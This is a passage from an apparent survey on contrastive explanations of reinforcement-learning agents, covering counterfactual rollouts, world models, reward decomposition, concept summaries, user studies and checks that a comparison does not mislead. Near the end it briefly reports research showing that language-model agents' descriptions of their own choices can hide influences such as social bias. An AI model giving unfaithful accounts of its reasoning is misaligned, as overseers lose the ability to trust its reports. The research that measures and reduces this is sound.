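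This is common in contrastive rollouts, because different actions often lead to different places. One step after the junction, the robot is either in the corridor or on the ramp, so in this model a recorded trip along the corridor gives no information about the ramp at that step. The accurate caption for the ramp's video is "what usually happens on the ramp", not "what would have happened".

Two futures can overlap again later, so Kazemi and colleagues also measure influence over several steps. An alternative counts as influenced if, within k steps, it can reach a point where its possible next states overlap with those of the observed run at the same time step. A small k keeps the alternative close to what happened but can rule out every improvement. In a four-by-four grid, they started from a run in which the agent fell into a dangerous square at step 3. They found no better alternative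 when k was 6 or less, but when k was 7 the agent could reach the goal.

In the epidemic example, one of ten people is infected and the agent does nothing for seven steps. With no limit on k, the best single change is to vaccinate the infected person at once, which ends the epidemic. That is sensible advice, but the observed run no longer influences this alternative, so it isn't tailored to that outbreak.

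The loss of influence is a property of the Gumbel-max model, and other causal models that fit the same probabilities can give different answers. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore calculate the range of answers across all compatible models. For the slip, with no shared next states, that range is 0 to 20%, which includes the Gumbel-max model's 2%. Lally and colleagues (2026) explain that assumptions such as counterfactual stability don't limit the link between two actions that share no next states.

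A range is less satisfying than a single video, but it shows the uncertainty. However, it can become too wide to use. According to the 2026 paper, ranges without such assumptions are often as wide as 0 to 100%, and the looseness builds up over several steps.

### World models that reuse an observed outcome

*Counterfactual World Models* gets a single answer from an assumption about physics. If an action and a hidden disturbance act as separate forces, then over a short time the disturbance moves the system by about the same amount whatever the action. The foil's outcome is then

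observed outcome + predicted outcome of foil − predicted outcome of fact

Suppose a world model predicts that a boat will end up 10 metres north if it steers north and 10 metres east if it steers east. The boat steers north and ends up 10 metres north, but a current also carries it 3 metres east. By the formula, it would have ended up 13 metres east if it had steered east. The method needs no extra training and no recorded pairs of outcomes.

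The formula is exact if the two effects add together. For smooth motion with separate forces, the share of the disturbance's effect that the formula leaves unexplained shrinks with the square of the time step, so halving a short step cuts that share to about a quarter. The researchers also prove that no method with the same information can improve on this rate in the worst case.

The method was tested on rendered simulators, where the true counterfactual could be calculated. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true outcomes that each method explained. A negative score means that a method predicted the outcomes less accurately than always guessing their average would.

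| Test | Ordinary world model | With the observed outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Four simulators, including a robot hand and a ball-in-cup game | 38–46% | 86–96% |
| Robot hand with a fault that scales the command | 41–42% | −13% to 11% |

On the same four simulators, a predictor given the true physics but not the observed outcome scored about 50%. Having the observed outcome therefore helped more than having a perfect model without it. On a fifth simulator, of an underwater vehicle, the method needed sixteen times as much training data to reach 90–94%.

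The researchers also asked which action would have reached a goal in an event that had just occurred. The method found such an action in 35–69% of events, compared with 9–25% for the ordinary world model and 14–23% for a planner with the true simulator but no observed outcome.

The fault in the second row breaks the assumption because its effect depends on the action. Contacts between objects also break it, and the paper lists braking on ice as another failure. A slip on a wet ramp is similar, so the formula suits a question about a robot in a steady wind better than it suits the porter's question. Records can show signs of the problem, for example if outcomes vary more after one action than after another, but they can't confirm that the assumption holds.

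Kim and colleagues also build counterfactual world models, but train them to reuse noise. If a simulator can produce pairs of outcomes with the same noise, the model learns from those pairs. Otherwise, they train a diffusion model, which generates pictures from random noise. They run it backwards to find noise that reproduces the observed picture, then use that noise and a different action to generate a new picture.

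They tried the diffusion version on Chrome's dinosaur game, in which a dinosaur avoids cacti and birds. When they changed "stand" to "jump", the pictures mostly kept the same obstacles, with a pixel error of 2.34, against 9.57 for an ordinary world model. Agents trained with these pictures hit 3.8% of obstacles, against 7.9% for those trained with the ordinary model. The 7.9% figure varied so much across the 15 training runs (a standard deviation of 14 points) that a few failed runs may account for much of the gap.

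Kim and colleagues can train without knowing which causal model is true, because any model that matches the environment's probabilities gives the right training signal on average. But matching those probabilities doesn't guarantee a correct explanation of one particular run. In the dinosaur game, keeping the obstacles is reasonable because the game generates them independently of what the dinosaur does. On the ramp, two models that predict equally well could start from the same recorded slip, and one could show the slow robot falling while the other shows it arriving safely.

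## Showing raw states or summarised outcomes

Once both futures have been simulated, the maker still has to decide what to show the viewer. The detour and the ramp could appear as two videos, the numbers 10 and 8.1, or something in between. A more summarised display is quicker to read but depends more on someone's earlier decision about what matters.

| Display | Example for the ramp | What it keeps | What it drops | Who chose the vocabulary |
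|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video or list of states | A clip of the crossing | Everything the simulator draws, in order | What the agent values | The simulator's programmer |
| Map of expected visits | A floor plan shaded by how often the robot expects to be at each spot | Places and frequencies | The order of events | Whoever defined the states |
| Concepts and events | "On ramp", "delivered", "damaged" | Events that have a name | Everything else | A developer or the users |
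| Reward components | Delivery +18, time −3.9, damage −6 | What the agent gains and loses | When, where and how likely | The designer of the reward |
| One value | 8.1 | The ranking of the actions | All reasons for it | The designer of the reward |
| A sentence | "The ramp is faster but can damage the robot" | One or two differences | Everything the writer left out | The writer, who may be a language model |

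A video can reveal things that nobody thought to name, such as a robot leaning to one side, but viewers have to work out for themselves what matters. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni et al., 2020) argues that watching a demonstration takes effort and can still leave the viewer confused. It uses a modified version of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to reach a key guarded by a skull. The agent jumps over the skull, and a viewer asks why it didn't attack. In a video, the attack would look like a success, but the viewer wouldn't see that it costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

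### Maps of expected visits

A single value has the opposite problem, because it can hide which route the agent expects to follow. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* gives an example in which two routes from the same state both earn 2, so the state's value is 2 whichever route the agent expects to follow. Yau and colleagues conclude that developers have to record the expected states while the agent trains, because they can't always recover those states afterwards.

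Their belief map, H(s, a), records how often the agent expects to visit each state after taking action a, with later visits discounted where the agent discounts. Each time the agent updates a Q-value, the same rule updates the map. For agents that store their values in a table, with both the values and the map starting at zero, the two always agree:

Q(s, a) = sum over all states and actions of (expected visits × reward)

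For the ramp, the expected counts are 1 for each of the first two steps, 0.9 for the third step without a slip, 0.1 for a slip and 0.9 for a delivery. Multiplying each count by its reward and adding the results gives −1 − 1 − 0.9 − 6.1 + 17.1 = 8.1.

A belief map can show a mistaken expectation that a rollout would miss. Yau and colleagues trained one agent to play blackjack from a small, fixed set of past games. Its belief map showed that it stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated how often it would go over 21. A rollout draws cards with the correct probabilities, so it wouldn't show this error.

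The map does not show the order of events. In the taxi task, the outward and return journeys are drawn on top of each other, so a viewer has to guess which comes first. The method also works best for small problems whose states fit in a picture, and agreement with the Q-values is not guaranteed for neural networks. For larger problems, Yau and colleagues suggest mapping concepts instead of states, so that a chess program's move could be explained by its prediction that it will pin a knight later.

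### Translating states into concepts and outcomes

*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* translates simulated states in two steps. First, a function k takes a state and returns the concepts that apply to it, such as "next to a wall" or "in the forest" in the paper's grid world. Then a function t takes those concepts and an action and returns the probability of each outcome, such as reaching the goal or falling into a trap.

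Developers build both functions from yes-or-no classifiers, one for each concept or outcome, and can train them while the agent explores. The agent still learns from the original states and rewards, so the translation doesn't change its behaviour. A template turns the result into a sentence that gives the agent's most common action over the next n steps, the situations it will meet, and the good and bad outcomes.

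The developer decides which outcomes count as good or bad. Sreedharan and colleagues question whether this is always possible. The junction example gives some support to their doubt, because an early delivery is good if someone is waiting for the parcel but bad if the office is still locked.

Small classifier errors add up over a rollout. Suppose a damage detector gives the wrong answer for 1% of states, independently each time. Over the ten steps of the detour, which never damages the robot, it will report damage at least once on 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of trips. It will report damage on about 13% of ramp trips, where the real risk is 10%. The summary therefore makes the two routes look almost equally dangerous. If the simulator records decisive events such as damage, the maker can reduce this problem by taking them directly from the simulator.

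### Two ways to take the difference

After the translation, each future is a list of concepts and outcomes. Van der Waa and colleagues describe two ways to compare the lists. The relative complement keeps only what is unique to one list, usually the fact's, while the symmetric difference keeps what is unique to either list. For example, the detour's list might be "corridor, delivery, late arrival" and the ramp's "slope, delivery, early arrival, damage".

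| Comparison | What remains |
|---|---|
| Unique to the detour | Corridor, late arrival |
| Unique to either route | Detour: corridor, late arrival. Ramp: slope, early arrival, damage |

A viewer who sees only the first row will think the robot chose a slow route for no reason. The robot takes the detour to avoid damage, which appears only on the ramp's list. The relative complement of the fact has this weakness whenever an agent acts to avoid something, but it works well when the agent acts to gain something, such as a battery charge available only along the detour.

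Both comparisons remove "delivery" because it appears on both lists, although the detour always ends in delivery and the ramp does only nine times in ten. The maker can avoid this by keeping the probability next to each item and removing only items that are about equally likely on both sides. Both comparisons would also leave out the damage if the maker had built the ramp's list from the most likely path, on which the robot doesn't slip.

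The paper's formula compares pairs, each containing the concepts at a step and the outcome of the action. "Delivered from the corridor" and "delivered from the slope" are different pairs, so delivery would appear as unique to each route. A designer who wants shared outcomes to cancel out has to compare outcomes separately from concepts.

In their survey, van der Waa and colleagues used the relative complement for the example explanations and varied whether the agent's own behaviour was the fact or the foil. They didn't test whether people understand more from the symmetric difference.

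### Concepts that answer the viewer's foil

A complete list of differences can be long, and most of it may not answer the viewer's question. Sreedharan and colleagues select only the concepts needed to explain why the viewer's plan is worse. The users supply the vocabulary, and a classifier learns to recognise each concept from examples. The system then runs the viewer's plan in the agent's own model of the task. If the plan fails at some step, it looks for a condition that was missing:

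1. List every concept that is absent from the state where the action failed.
2. Sample other states near the two plans and try the same action there.
3. Whenever the action works in a state without one of the listed concepts, cross that concept off, because the action evidently doesn't need it.
4. Report one of the concepts that remain.

Suppose the robot can't move forward at the top of the stairs, where the conditions "no steps ahead", "door in sight" and "daylight" are all false. Elsewhere, it can move forward at night and with no door in sight. That leaves only "no steps ahead", so the explanation is that the robot can't move forward when there are steps ahead.

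If the viewer's plan works but costs more than the agent's, the system looks for the concepts that raise its cost. It estimates the lowest cost of an action in any state where a given concept holds, and produces statements such as "attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500". It starts with one concept per step and includes more until these minimums total more than the cost of the agent's plan.

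Either search can end without an answer, in which case the system reports that the vocabulary is incomplete. This is a useful safeguard, because many other summaries would leave out whatever has no name. If "wet floor" were missing from the list, for example, the developer would learn that the users' words can't explain the failure.

Sreedharan and colleagues also allow for classifier errors by measuring how often each classifier is wrong and treating its output as uncertain evidence. Each concept starts with a probability of being the missing condition, and every sampled state raises or lowers that probability. The system drops a concept only when its probability falls below a threshold (0.01 in the experiments).

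Common concepts are hard to confirm this way. Suppose a concept starts with a probability of 50%, its classifier is perfect, and the action works in ten sampled states that all contain the concept. If the concept appears in half of all states, its probability rises to 99.9%. If it appears in 90% of them, its probability rises only to 74%, because all ten states would often contain it anyway. In one Montezuma's Revenge case, the correct concept ended at 51% for this reason, although the system had ruled out the others.

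The researchers warn that explanations in the user's own terms can easily reinforce the user's existing beliefs about the task. A designer can help limit this by withholding any explanation whose probability falls below a chosen level.

Graduate students evaluated the explanations in two studies. In the first, 19 of 20 preferred hearing the missing condition to hearing only which action had failed, and 16 of 20 preferred the cost explanation to a plain list of costs per step. In the second, students played a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push a box. Each time they made an impossible move, 23 students saw the missing condition, while 25 saw a picture that highlighted the areas an AI agent would attend to. Students shown the missing condition finished in 44 seconds on average, and those shown the picture took 134. The researchers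 had discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those students didn't confirm that they had looked at the explanation.

These results favour words over highlighted pictures, but no group watched a rollout of the failed plan. The method also assumes that an action always has the same result. It can explain why the robot avoids the stairs, but it would need an extension to explain why the robot avoids a ramp that is dangerous one time in ten.

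### Matching the detail to the viewer

Different people may need different detail from the same comparison. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) gives the example of a Mars rover that returns to its base before observing a sandstorm. An operator needs to hear that the rover must fetch a new battery pack to observe the storm for 30 minutes. The rover's lead designer may learn more from the number of the battery pack it is carrying.

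Their system represents each level of understanding as a version of the rover's task model with some facts removed. The viewer's version is unknown, but the foil must look possible in it, so the system considers only versions that allow the foil. It then searches for the smallest set of facts that rules out the foil in all of them. In a simplified example, a viewer expects the rover to drive straight to a rock and sample it. The system explains only that sampling requires a battery level above 75%, and leaves out the rover's other battery thresholds and its storage.

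At the junction, a visitor might only need to know that robots sometimes slip on the ramp. An engineer would also want to know that the risk is 10%, at which step the slip occurs and how fast the robot is moving. The method assumes that the viewer's understanding is incomplete but otherwise correct, so it wouldn't work for someone who thinks the robot can climb stairs.

### Groupings that maximise the difference

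An algorithm can also choose the vocabulary for the summary. In *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022) group states into regions so that the behaviours being compared differ as much as possible. They use this to compare an agent's behaviour at different stages of training, but the same calculation works for two sets of rollouts.

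The algorithm starts with a single region that contains every state. At each step it tries many ways to cut a region in two, such as "left or right of x = 3", and keeps the cut that most increases the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two behaviours with equal weight, this is

divergence = H(average of J₁ and J₂) − average of H(J₁) and H(J₂)

where J₁ and J₂ give how often each behaviour moves between each pair of regions, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the moves are. The divergence is 0 if the two behaviours make the same moves equally often, and 1 bit if they have no moves in common. Every cut also carries a fixed penalty, α, and the algorithm stops when no cut gains more than that.

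In a maze with two walls, the algorithm produced 12 regions, and two of its first three cuts fell exactly on the walls. This makes sense because learning to get past the walls was a large part of what changed during training. People then have to name the regions, as Bewley and colleagues did for a simulated moon landing.

A vocabulary chosen this way can exaggerate a difference, partly because the algorithm may pick a feature that differs only by chance. Suppose two actions are equally likely to lead to any given future, and the maker simulates ten runs of each. The maker then checks 20 unrelated yes-or-no features, each of which occurs in half of all runs on average. There is a 57% chance that at least one feature will differ by five runs or more, such as seven runs out of ten after one action and two after the other. An algorithm that searches for the biggest difference will pick such a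 feature. Bewley and colleagues ran a relevant check on the time periods their method finds. They let an agent act at random for 250 episodes before it started to learn, and the method placed no boundaries in the random phase. But that test used hundreds of episodes, and a comparison of two actions may use only a few runs.

Divergence also doesn't measure how much a difference matters. At the junction, if the shared start and finish have a region of their own, one cut between the corridor and the ramp distinguishes every move on one route from every move on the other. The divergence is then at its maximum of 1 bit, although the routes differ by only 1.9 points in expected return. No further cut can increase the divergence, so the algorithm stops before it separates damaged robots from undamaged ones. The summary would show that one robot takes the corridor and the other takes the ramp, which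 the viewer already knows.

To guard against both problems, the maker can choose the regions from one set of rollouts, measure the difference on a new set, and print the difference in return beside that measurement. Showing how much the two futures have in common also helps.

### Reward components

Reward decomposition splits a Q-value by the kind of reward it comes from. In the version that Amitai and colleagues use, the agent's neural network has a separate output for each kind of reward, and the outputs add up to the full Q-value. For the robot, the components are as follows.

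| Component | Detour | Ramp | Detour's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +20 | 0.9 × 20 = +18 | 2 |
| Time | −10 | −(0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3) = −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Damage | 0 | 0.1 × −60 = −6 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 |

This is a short answer to "why not the ramp?" The ramp gains 6.1 points by saving time but loses 6 to damage and 2 to failed deliveries. Neither the two videos nor the totals show these trade-offs.

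Components still don't show how a penalty arises. A −6 for damage could come from a scratch on every trip or from a 10% chance of a broken robot, and a porter might react very differently to the two.

If the vocabulary has no word for damage, the ramp's remaining components total 14.1 and the detour's total 10, so the ramp seems to be ahead by 4.1.

Comparing the sum of the reward components with the full Q-value is a simple way to check whether any are missing. Here the components shown add up to 14.1 and the Q-value is 8.1, so the missing ones total −6. A bar labelled "other" would make this gap visible. A list of concepts has no total to compare against, so its maker has to look for omissions in other ways, for example by checking whether the summary can account for the agent's choice.

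### The COViz user studies

Amitai and colleagues tested whether rollouts and reward components work better together. They trained three driving agents that received different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane. For each agent, participants watched four moments with explanations and judged which of two rewards the agent prioritised. All the agents had the same penalty for collisions, and the charts had no bar for it. The omission didn't matter in the study because no question concerned collisions, but the same chart would be a poor way to explain why an agent brakes to avoid one.

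In the first study, each participant saw one kind of explanation. The researchers recruited 147 people online and analysed 115, after removing those who failed an attention check or finished unusually fast. In the second study, 49 people (of 50 recruited) saw all three kinds and ranked them. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| What participants saw | First study | Second study |
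|---|---|---|
| Video summary with no explanation | 0.31 | – |
| Rollouts | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Rollouts and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Combining rollouts with reward bars was significantly better than using either alone in both studies (p < 0.001). The two did not differ significantly when used separately (p = 0.22 and p = 0.064). The combination helped most with an agent whose two preferred rewards, for changing lanes and for keeping right, tend to occur together.

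The scores are hard to compare with guessing. Amitai and colleagues describe 0.42 and 0.45 as better than random, but guessing between two rewards would be right half the time. Their description would make sense if participants had more than two possible answers. The differences between groups don't depend on how well guessing would do.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from combining two formats. The reward bars shown alone appear to have covered only the agent's chosen action, while the combined display also had bars for the foil, so only the combined group saw a numerical contrast between the two. A fifth group with bars for both actions and no video would show whether the rollouts added anything.

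Participants' opinions didn't match their scores. In the second study, 26 of the 49 (53%) ranked the combination last and 28 (57%) ranked the rollouts first. One participant called the combination too confusing. Participants always saw the combination last, so practice may have raised its scores or tiredness may have lowered them, but the first study doesn't have this problem and found almost the same scores. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between groups in either study. In the first, the people who saw no explanation answered the fewest questions correctly but had the highest average satisfaction (5.4 out of 7).

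These 2023 results come from a single driving task. They support showing both videos and components, perhaps with the components hidden until the viewer asks for them. Amitai and colleagues suggest something similar to reduce the load on viewers.

### Showing only the differences

A 2022 experiment suggests that leaving out everything two behaviours share can make an explanation harder to use. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez asked people to predict an agent's next move in a maze using a decision tree, a diagram of yes-or-no questions that lead to an action.

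A complete tree gave the agent's action at every end point, or leaf. A contrastive tree gave the action only where the agent departed from "Alice", a character whose rule participants had memorised. Alice went up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and stayed put if blocked. Where the agent acted as Alice would, the leaves were labelled "same as Alice". Small trees were three questions deep with 4 or 5 leaves, and large ones were five deep with 9 or 10. Each participant answered one question for every combination of sizes with each kind of tree.

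| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Rated easier | Correct (complete, contrastive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete | 86%, 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83%, 72% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84%, 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference | 90%, 80% |

The contrastive tree was never significantly better than the complete one, even when it was about half the size, and none of the differences in accuracy were significant. Narayanan and colleagues think that keeping Alice's rule in mind may have taken extra effort, and they expect contrastive trees to do better against complete trees much larger than the ones they tested.

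The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions twice. The results therefore come from people who can already read such trees and may not hold for a general audience.

They may not carry over to rollouts either. A tree describes what an agent does in every state, while a rollout shows what follows one action. Participants also had to remember Alice's rule, whereas someone comparing two rollouts can see both on the screen. The finding is more relevant to captions. The caption "Same as the detour, except for a risk of damage" makes the viewer look up the detour, while "delivers in 4 steps, with a 10% risk of damage" can be understood on its own.

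Complete descriptions shown side by side can still leave viewers with a lot to work out. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants answered six questions about how a team of agents coordinated its tasks. On average, they got 3.1 right with side-by-side diagrams, one for each agent, and 4.25 with the paper's summaries. The task was different from comparing two actions, so this evidence is indirect.

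The best examples to show may also depend on how viewers generalise from them. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found that people generalise differently in different contexts. Choosing examples to match how people reason in a given context can improve their predictions of what the agent will do.

### Summaries written by language models

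A language model can turn a rollout into a few sentences without a template or a fixed vocabulary, but it can also add events that never happened. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how the input affects such errors. Their agents, a medic and an engineer, searched a damaged building. Some followed a "rescue" strategy and cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others followed a "search" strategy and explored every room first.

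GPT-4 explained the agents' actions from one of three inputs. The first was only a description of the task, and the second added a sequence of states and actions. For the third, the researchers trained a decision tree to imitate the agent, then gave GPT-4 the branch that applied to the current state. An expert checked 20 explanations in each condition. The table shows how often GPT-4 named the correct strategy when the agent's next move fitted both strategies.

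| Input to GPT-4 | Rescue strategy | Search strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 70% | 0% |
| States and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Branch of the decision tree | 90% | 90% |

Without the tree, GPT-4 probably assumed that rescuers would go straight to the rubble, which is plausible but wrong for the agents that searched first. A language model that summarises the ramp's rollout could make the same kind of mistake by calling the robot cautious because cautious robots avoid ramps.

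The tree didn't always help. When search agents had a short-term goal, GPT-4 identified it less often with the tree (70% of cases) than with states and actions (95%). The tree also only imitates the agent, so any difference between the two carries over into the explanation. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may make fewer errors.

Viewers can't be relied on to catch these errors, since Zhang and colleagues report that laypeople tend to struggle to identify invented facts. The maker therefore needs a separate check, such as a program that detects statements a source doesn't support. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) present one in *FaithLens* that also explains its verdicts, and they report that it outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 across 12 tasks. Those tasks involved text, so the maker would first have to convert the rollout to a text log, and the program's accuracy on such logs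 is unknown.

A more direct safeguard is to have the language model cite evidence from the rollouts for each claim. For the ramp, "10% risk of damage" should come with the number of simulated runs and the step at which the slip occurred, both of which ordinary code can check. Claims about motives, such as "the robot is cautious", don't correspond to any simulated step, so the maker should leave them out or support them with the agent's values.

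Some agents are language models and can describe their own choices. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, reports that such descriptions can hide influences on an answer, including social bias, or mislead readers about which medical evidence mattered. Training can reduce the problem. Cheah (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded two small models for disclosing the factors that affected their decisions, and their scores on a measure of faithfulness rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. Even after such training, the agent's description is separate evidence from the rollouts, and the display should label it as the agent's own.

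## Testing whether the finished comparison misleads

Suppose a seven-step video shows the most likely path on each route, and the ramp leads by 23 points. The maker checks this result by changing one setting at a time. Averaging over chance outcomes, instead of using only the most likely path, cuts the ramp's lead to 15.1 points, and simulating ten steps instead of seven cuts it to 6. Changing both settings at once puts the detour ahead by 1.9 points, a reversal that the separate checks don't reveal.

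Whoever approves a display should vary its settings together, compare it with the agent's Q-values and with real runs, and test what viewers can do after watching it.

### Varying the settings together

Statisticians have a similar problem, because the same data can lead to different conclusions depending on how they analyse it. One response is multiverse analysis, in which researchers list all reasonable alternatives in advance, run every combination and interpret the results together. *Boba* (2020) describes this method and presents a software tool for it.

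When the ramp is the foil and the robot's own driving is the continuation policy, there are eight displays, one for each combination of four horizons and two ways to show chance.

| Horizon in steps | Most likely path | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tie | Tie |
| 3 | Tie | Detour ahead by 6 |
| 7 | Ramp ahead by 23 | Ramp ahead by 15.1 |
| 10 | Ramp ahead by 6 | Detour ahead by 1.9 |

Two displays show the detour as better, three show the ramp as better and three show a tie. The eight displays form 28 pairs, and 21 of those pairs (75%) give different messages. A share close to zero would mean that the message hardly depends on the settings.

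The count doesn't show which route is better, because it depends on which settings the maker includes. If the maker added horizons of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 steps, ten more displays would favour the ramp without any change in the robot or the building. The list should therefore include only settings that someone could defend. Displays that address different questions should also be counted separately. With the porter's slow crossing, four displays favour the ramp, one favours the detour and three show a tie, but these concern the porter's plan and belong in a separate table.

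The maker could respond to such a result by reporting the range. *Visualizing vastness* recommends multiverse analysis because it shows an author's preferred estimate beside the other possible ones. For the junction, the maker could show the preferred video with the note "Other settings give results from 23 points in favour of the ramp to 6 points in favour of the detour."

Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues found in *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) that seeing alternatives can reduce over-reliance on an AI agent. Their 48 participants answered a question about data, saw one or more defensible analyses by an agent, and then answered again. They gave too much weight to a single analysis with an extreme result, but their answers ended up closer to the middle of the range when they saw several. Participants rarely thought of specific alternatives themselves, so the maker of a comparison can't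 expect viewers to wonder what a different horizon would have shown. Following several analyses took more mental effort, and showing nine instead of three brought little further benefit.

The other way is to fix the settings by a rule stated before anyone sees the runs, so that nobody can pick the most convenient result. A suitable rule for the junction is "simulate until both trips end, and average over chance", which puts the detour ahead by 1.9. This is better here than reporting the range, because the range includes a seven-step cut-off, which is too short to judge a ten-step trip.

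A rule stated in advance can still be a bad one. "Always show seven steps", for example, would favour the ramp every time. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) makes a similar point about preregistration, in which researchers commit to their methods before a study. A preregistered study's conclusion still rests on one combination of choices and doesn't show what other combinations would have given. The maker of a comparison should therefore fix the rule in advance and also report how many other defensible settings give the same result.

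Even complete agreement can mislead. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) warns that several methods of explanation can agree for the wrong reasons. If the simulator wrongly treated the ramp as never slippery, four of the eight displays would favour the ramp, four would show a tie and none would favour the detour. The settings would conflict less than before, but every display would share that error.

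### Comparing the display with Q-values and real runs

If rollouts follow the agent's own policy to the end of the trip, their average return should match the Q-value of the first action. A mismatch can have several causes, and real trips help to tell them apart.

| Ramp's return in the display | Robot's Q-value | Average of many real trips | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, after two steps | 8.1 | 8.1 | The display stops too early |
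| 16, from ten runs | 8.1 | 8.1 | The sample happens to contain no slip |
| 16, from 620 runs | 8.1 | 8.1 | The simulator is wrong |
| 16, from 620 runs | −20 | 16 | The agent's estimate is wrong |
| 12.46, from 620 runs | 8.1 | 8.1 | The rollouts use the porter's slow crossing |
| 16, from 620 runs | 16 | 8.1 | Both the simulator and the agent are wrong |

The last row is the most dangerous because the display and the Q-value agree. This can happen if the agent learned its values inside the same world model that later produces the explanation. Foils are especially at risk. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* notes that an agent's world model is more likely to forget environment behavior that isn't directly relevant to the agent's policy.

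The maker should start with the easiest checks, which are to simulate more steps and more runs. A sample without a slip can make the estimate look more certain than it is. Ten deliveries that each return 16 have no spread, so the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. But a ramp with a 25% risk of a slip would still produce ten clean crossings about 6% of the time.

Real runs of the foil can do a lot of damage. The 29 crossings needed for a 95% chance of seeing a slip would damage the robot about three times on average. Records from other robots, or trials with a safety harness, would be better. The robot takes the detour every day, so checking that half of the comparison requires no extra trips, but those trips don't test the foil.

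If the simulator makes both trips two steps too long, both returns are wrong but the difference between them is still right. *WhatIf* describes this as an advantage for agents that compare predicted futures, since an error that doesn't depend on the action need not change which action ranks first. The maker should therefore check the difference between the two routes' returns as well as each return.

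The maker also needs to check that the rollout carries out the foil. The language model that writes replacement controllers for *TalkToAgent* can get them wrong. In a test with ten requests, checks by a second model greatly reduced failures. For the porter's crossing, a short script could confirm that the simulated robot stays slow for all six steps.

Sometimes the foil does better than the agent's action. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) generated alternatives to an agent's runs on Acrobot, a simulated two-part pendulum that has to swing up as quickly as possible, and compared two scores for choosing which run to explain. With the paper's own score, every alternative took longer than the agent's run, but several were quicker with a score based on gaps between Q-values. A quicker alternative is useful to someone who has to approve a display because it suggests that the agent could have done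 better, although the paper calls such an explanation confusing or incorrect. Choosing only runs in which every alternative is worse will hide the agent's mistakes.

### Searching for impossible futures

Some errors can be found without real runs because they break the rules of the environment. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) looked for such errors in an agent that plays Tug of War, a strategy game they built with the StarCraft 2 engine. Two players buy buildings that send troops along two lanes towards the other side's bases. Before each 30-second wave, the agent uses a learned model to simulate the next two waves. It pairs 20 of its own actions with 10 of its opponent's for the first wave, then 5 with 3 for the second, which gives up to 3,000 futures.

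Three developers of the system and two designers of the agent spent about four hours searching these futures for flaws. They used 13 games that the agent had lost, and focused on moments just before its estimated chance of winning dropped and moments when that estimate varied a lot between actions. They found several kinds of impossible prediction:

- A damaged base regained health, which the rules don't allow.
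- The opponent had troops that none of its buildings could produce.
- The game continued after the agent had lost its base, and the agent still gave itself a chance of winning.
- Two futures had different numbers of troops in the bottom lane, although both players had acted only in the top lane.

The last error shows up only when someone compares two futures, since each looks possible by itself.

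The team then wrote a script to search six lost games for bases that regained health. In four of those games, the agent had made this error shortly before it lost. That doesn't prove the error caused the losses, and the study has no comparison group or count of the flaws the team missed. The searchers also knew the system well. Lam and colleagues warn that searching without guidance is like looking for a needle in a haystack, so showing 3,000 futures to an ordinary viewer would probably reveal little.

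These futures were part of the agent's own planning, so an impossible one is direct evidence of a flaw in how the agent chooses. For an agent that doesn't plan, an impossible rollout shows only that the explainer's simulator is wrong. In both cases, a script can do most of the searching for impossible rollouts. At the junction, it could flag every rollout in which a damaged robot keeps moving or a parcel arrives twice. It would miss a ramp that never gets slippery, because a dry ramp is possible.

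### Testing what viewers can do

A display can pass all these checks and still mislead viewers. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers rely too much on asking people whether they understood or liked an explanation. They recommend tasks with answers that researchers can check, such as predicting the agent's next action, identifying its goal, or saying what would have to change for it to act differently. Each task has weaknesses; the next action, for example, may be easy to guess.

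The tester must ask questions whose answers are not already in the display. After viewers have watched the comparison of the detour and the ramp, the tester can ask what the robot would do at junctions that differ in one respect. The correct answers below assume that the robot knows the new conditions and values both routes accurately.

| Change at the junction | Detour's return | Ramp's expected return | Correct answer |
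|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of a slip falls to 5% | 10 | 12.05 | Ramp |
| The detour is 4 steps longer | 6 | 8.1 | Ramp |
| The risk of a slip rises to 15% | 10 | 4.15 | Detour |
| The ramp is 2 steps longer | 10 | 6.3 | Detour |

Someone who concludes that the robot never uses ramps will get only half of the questions right. The test also needs a group that answers the same questions without seeing the comparison.

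### Accurate videos that seemed to mislead

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested viewers on new situations. They trained an agent to reach a goal in a small four-room world. The agent always started in the same room during training, and it usually failed when it started in a different one.

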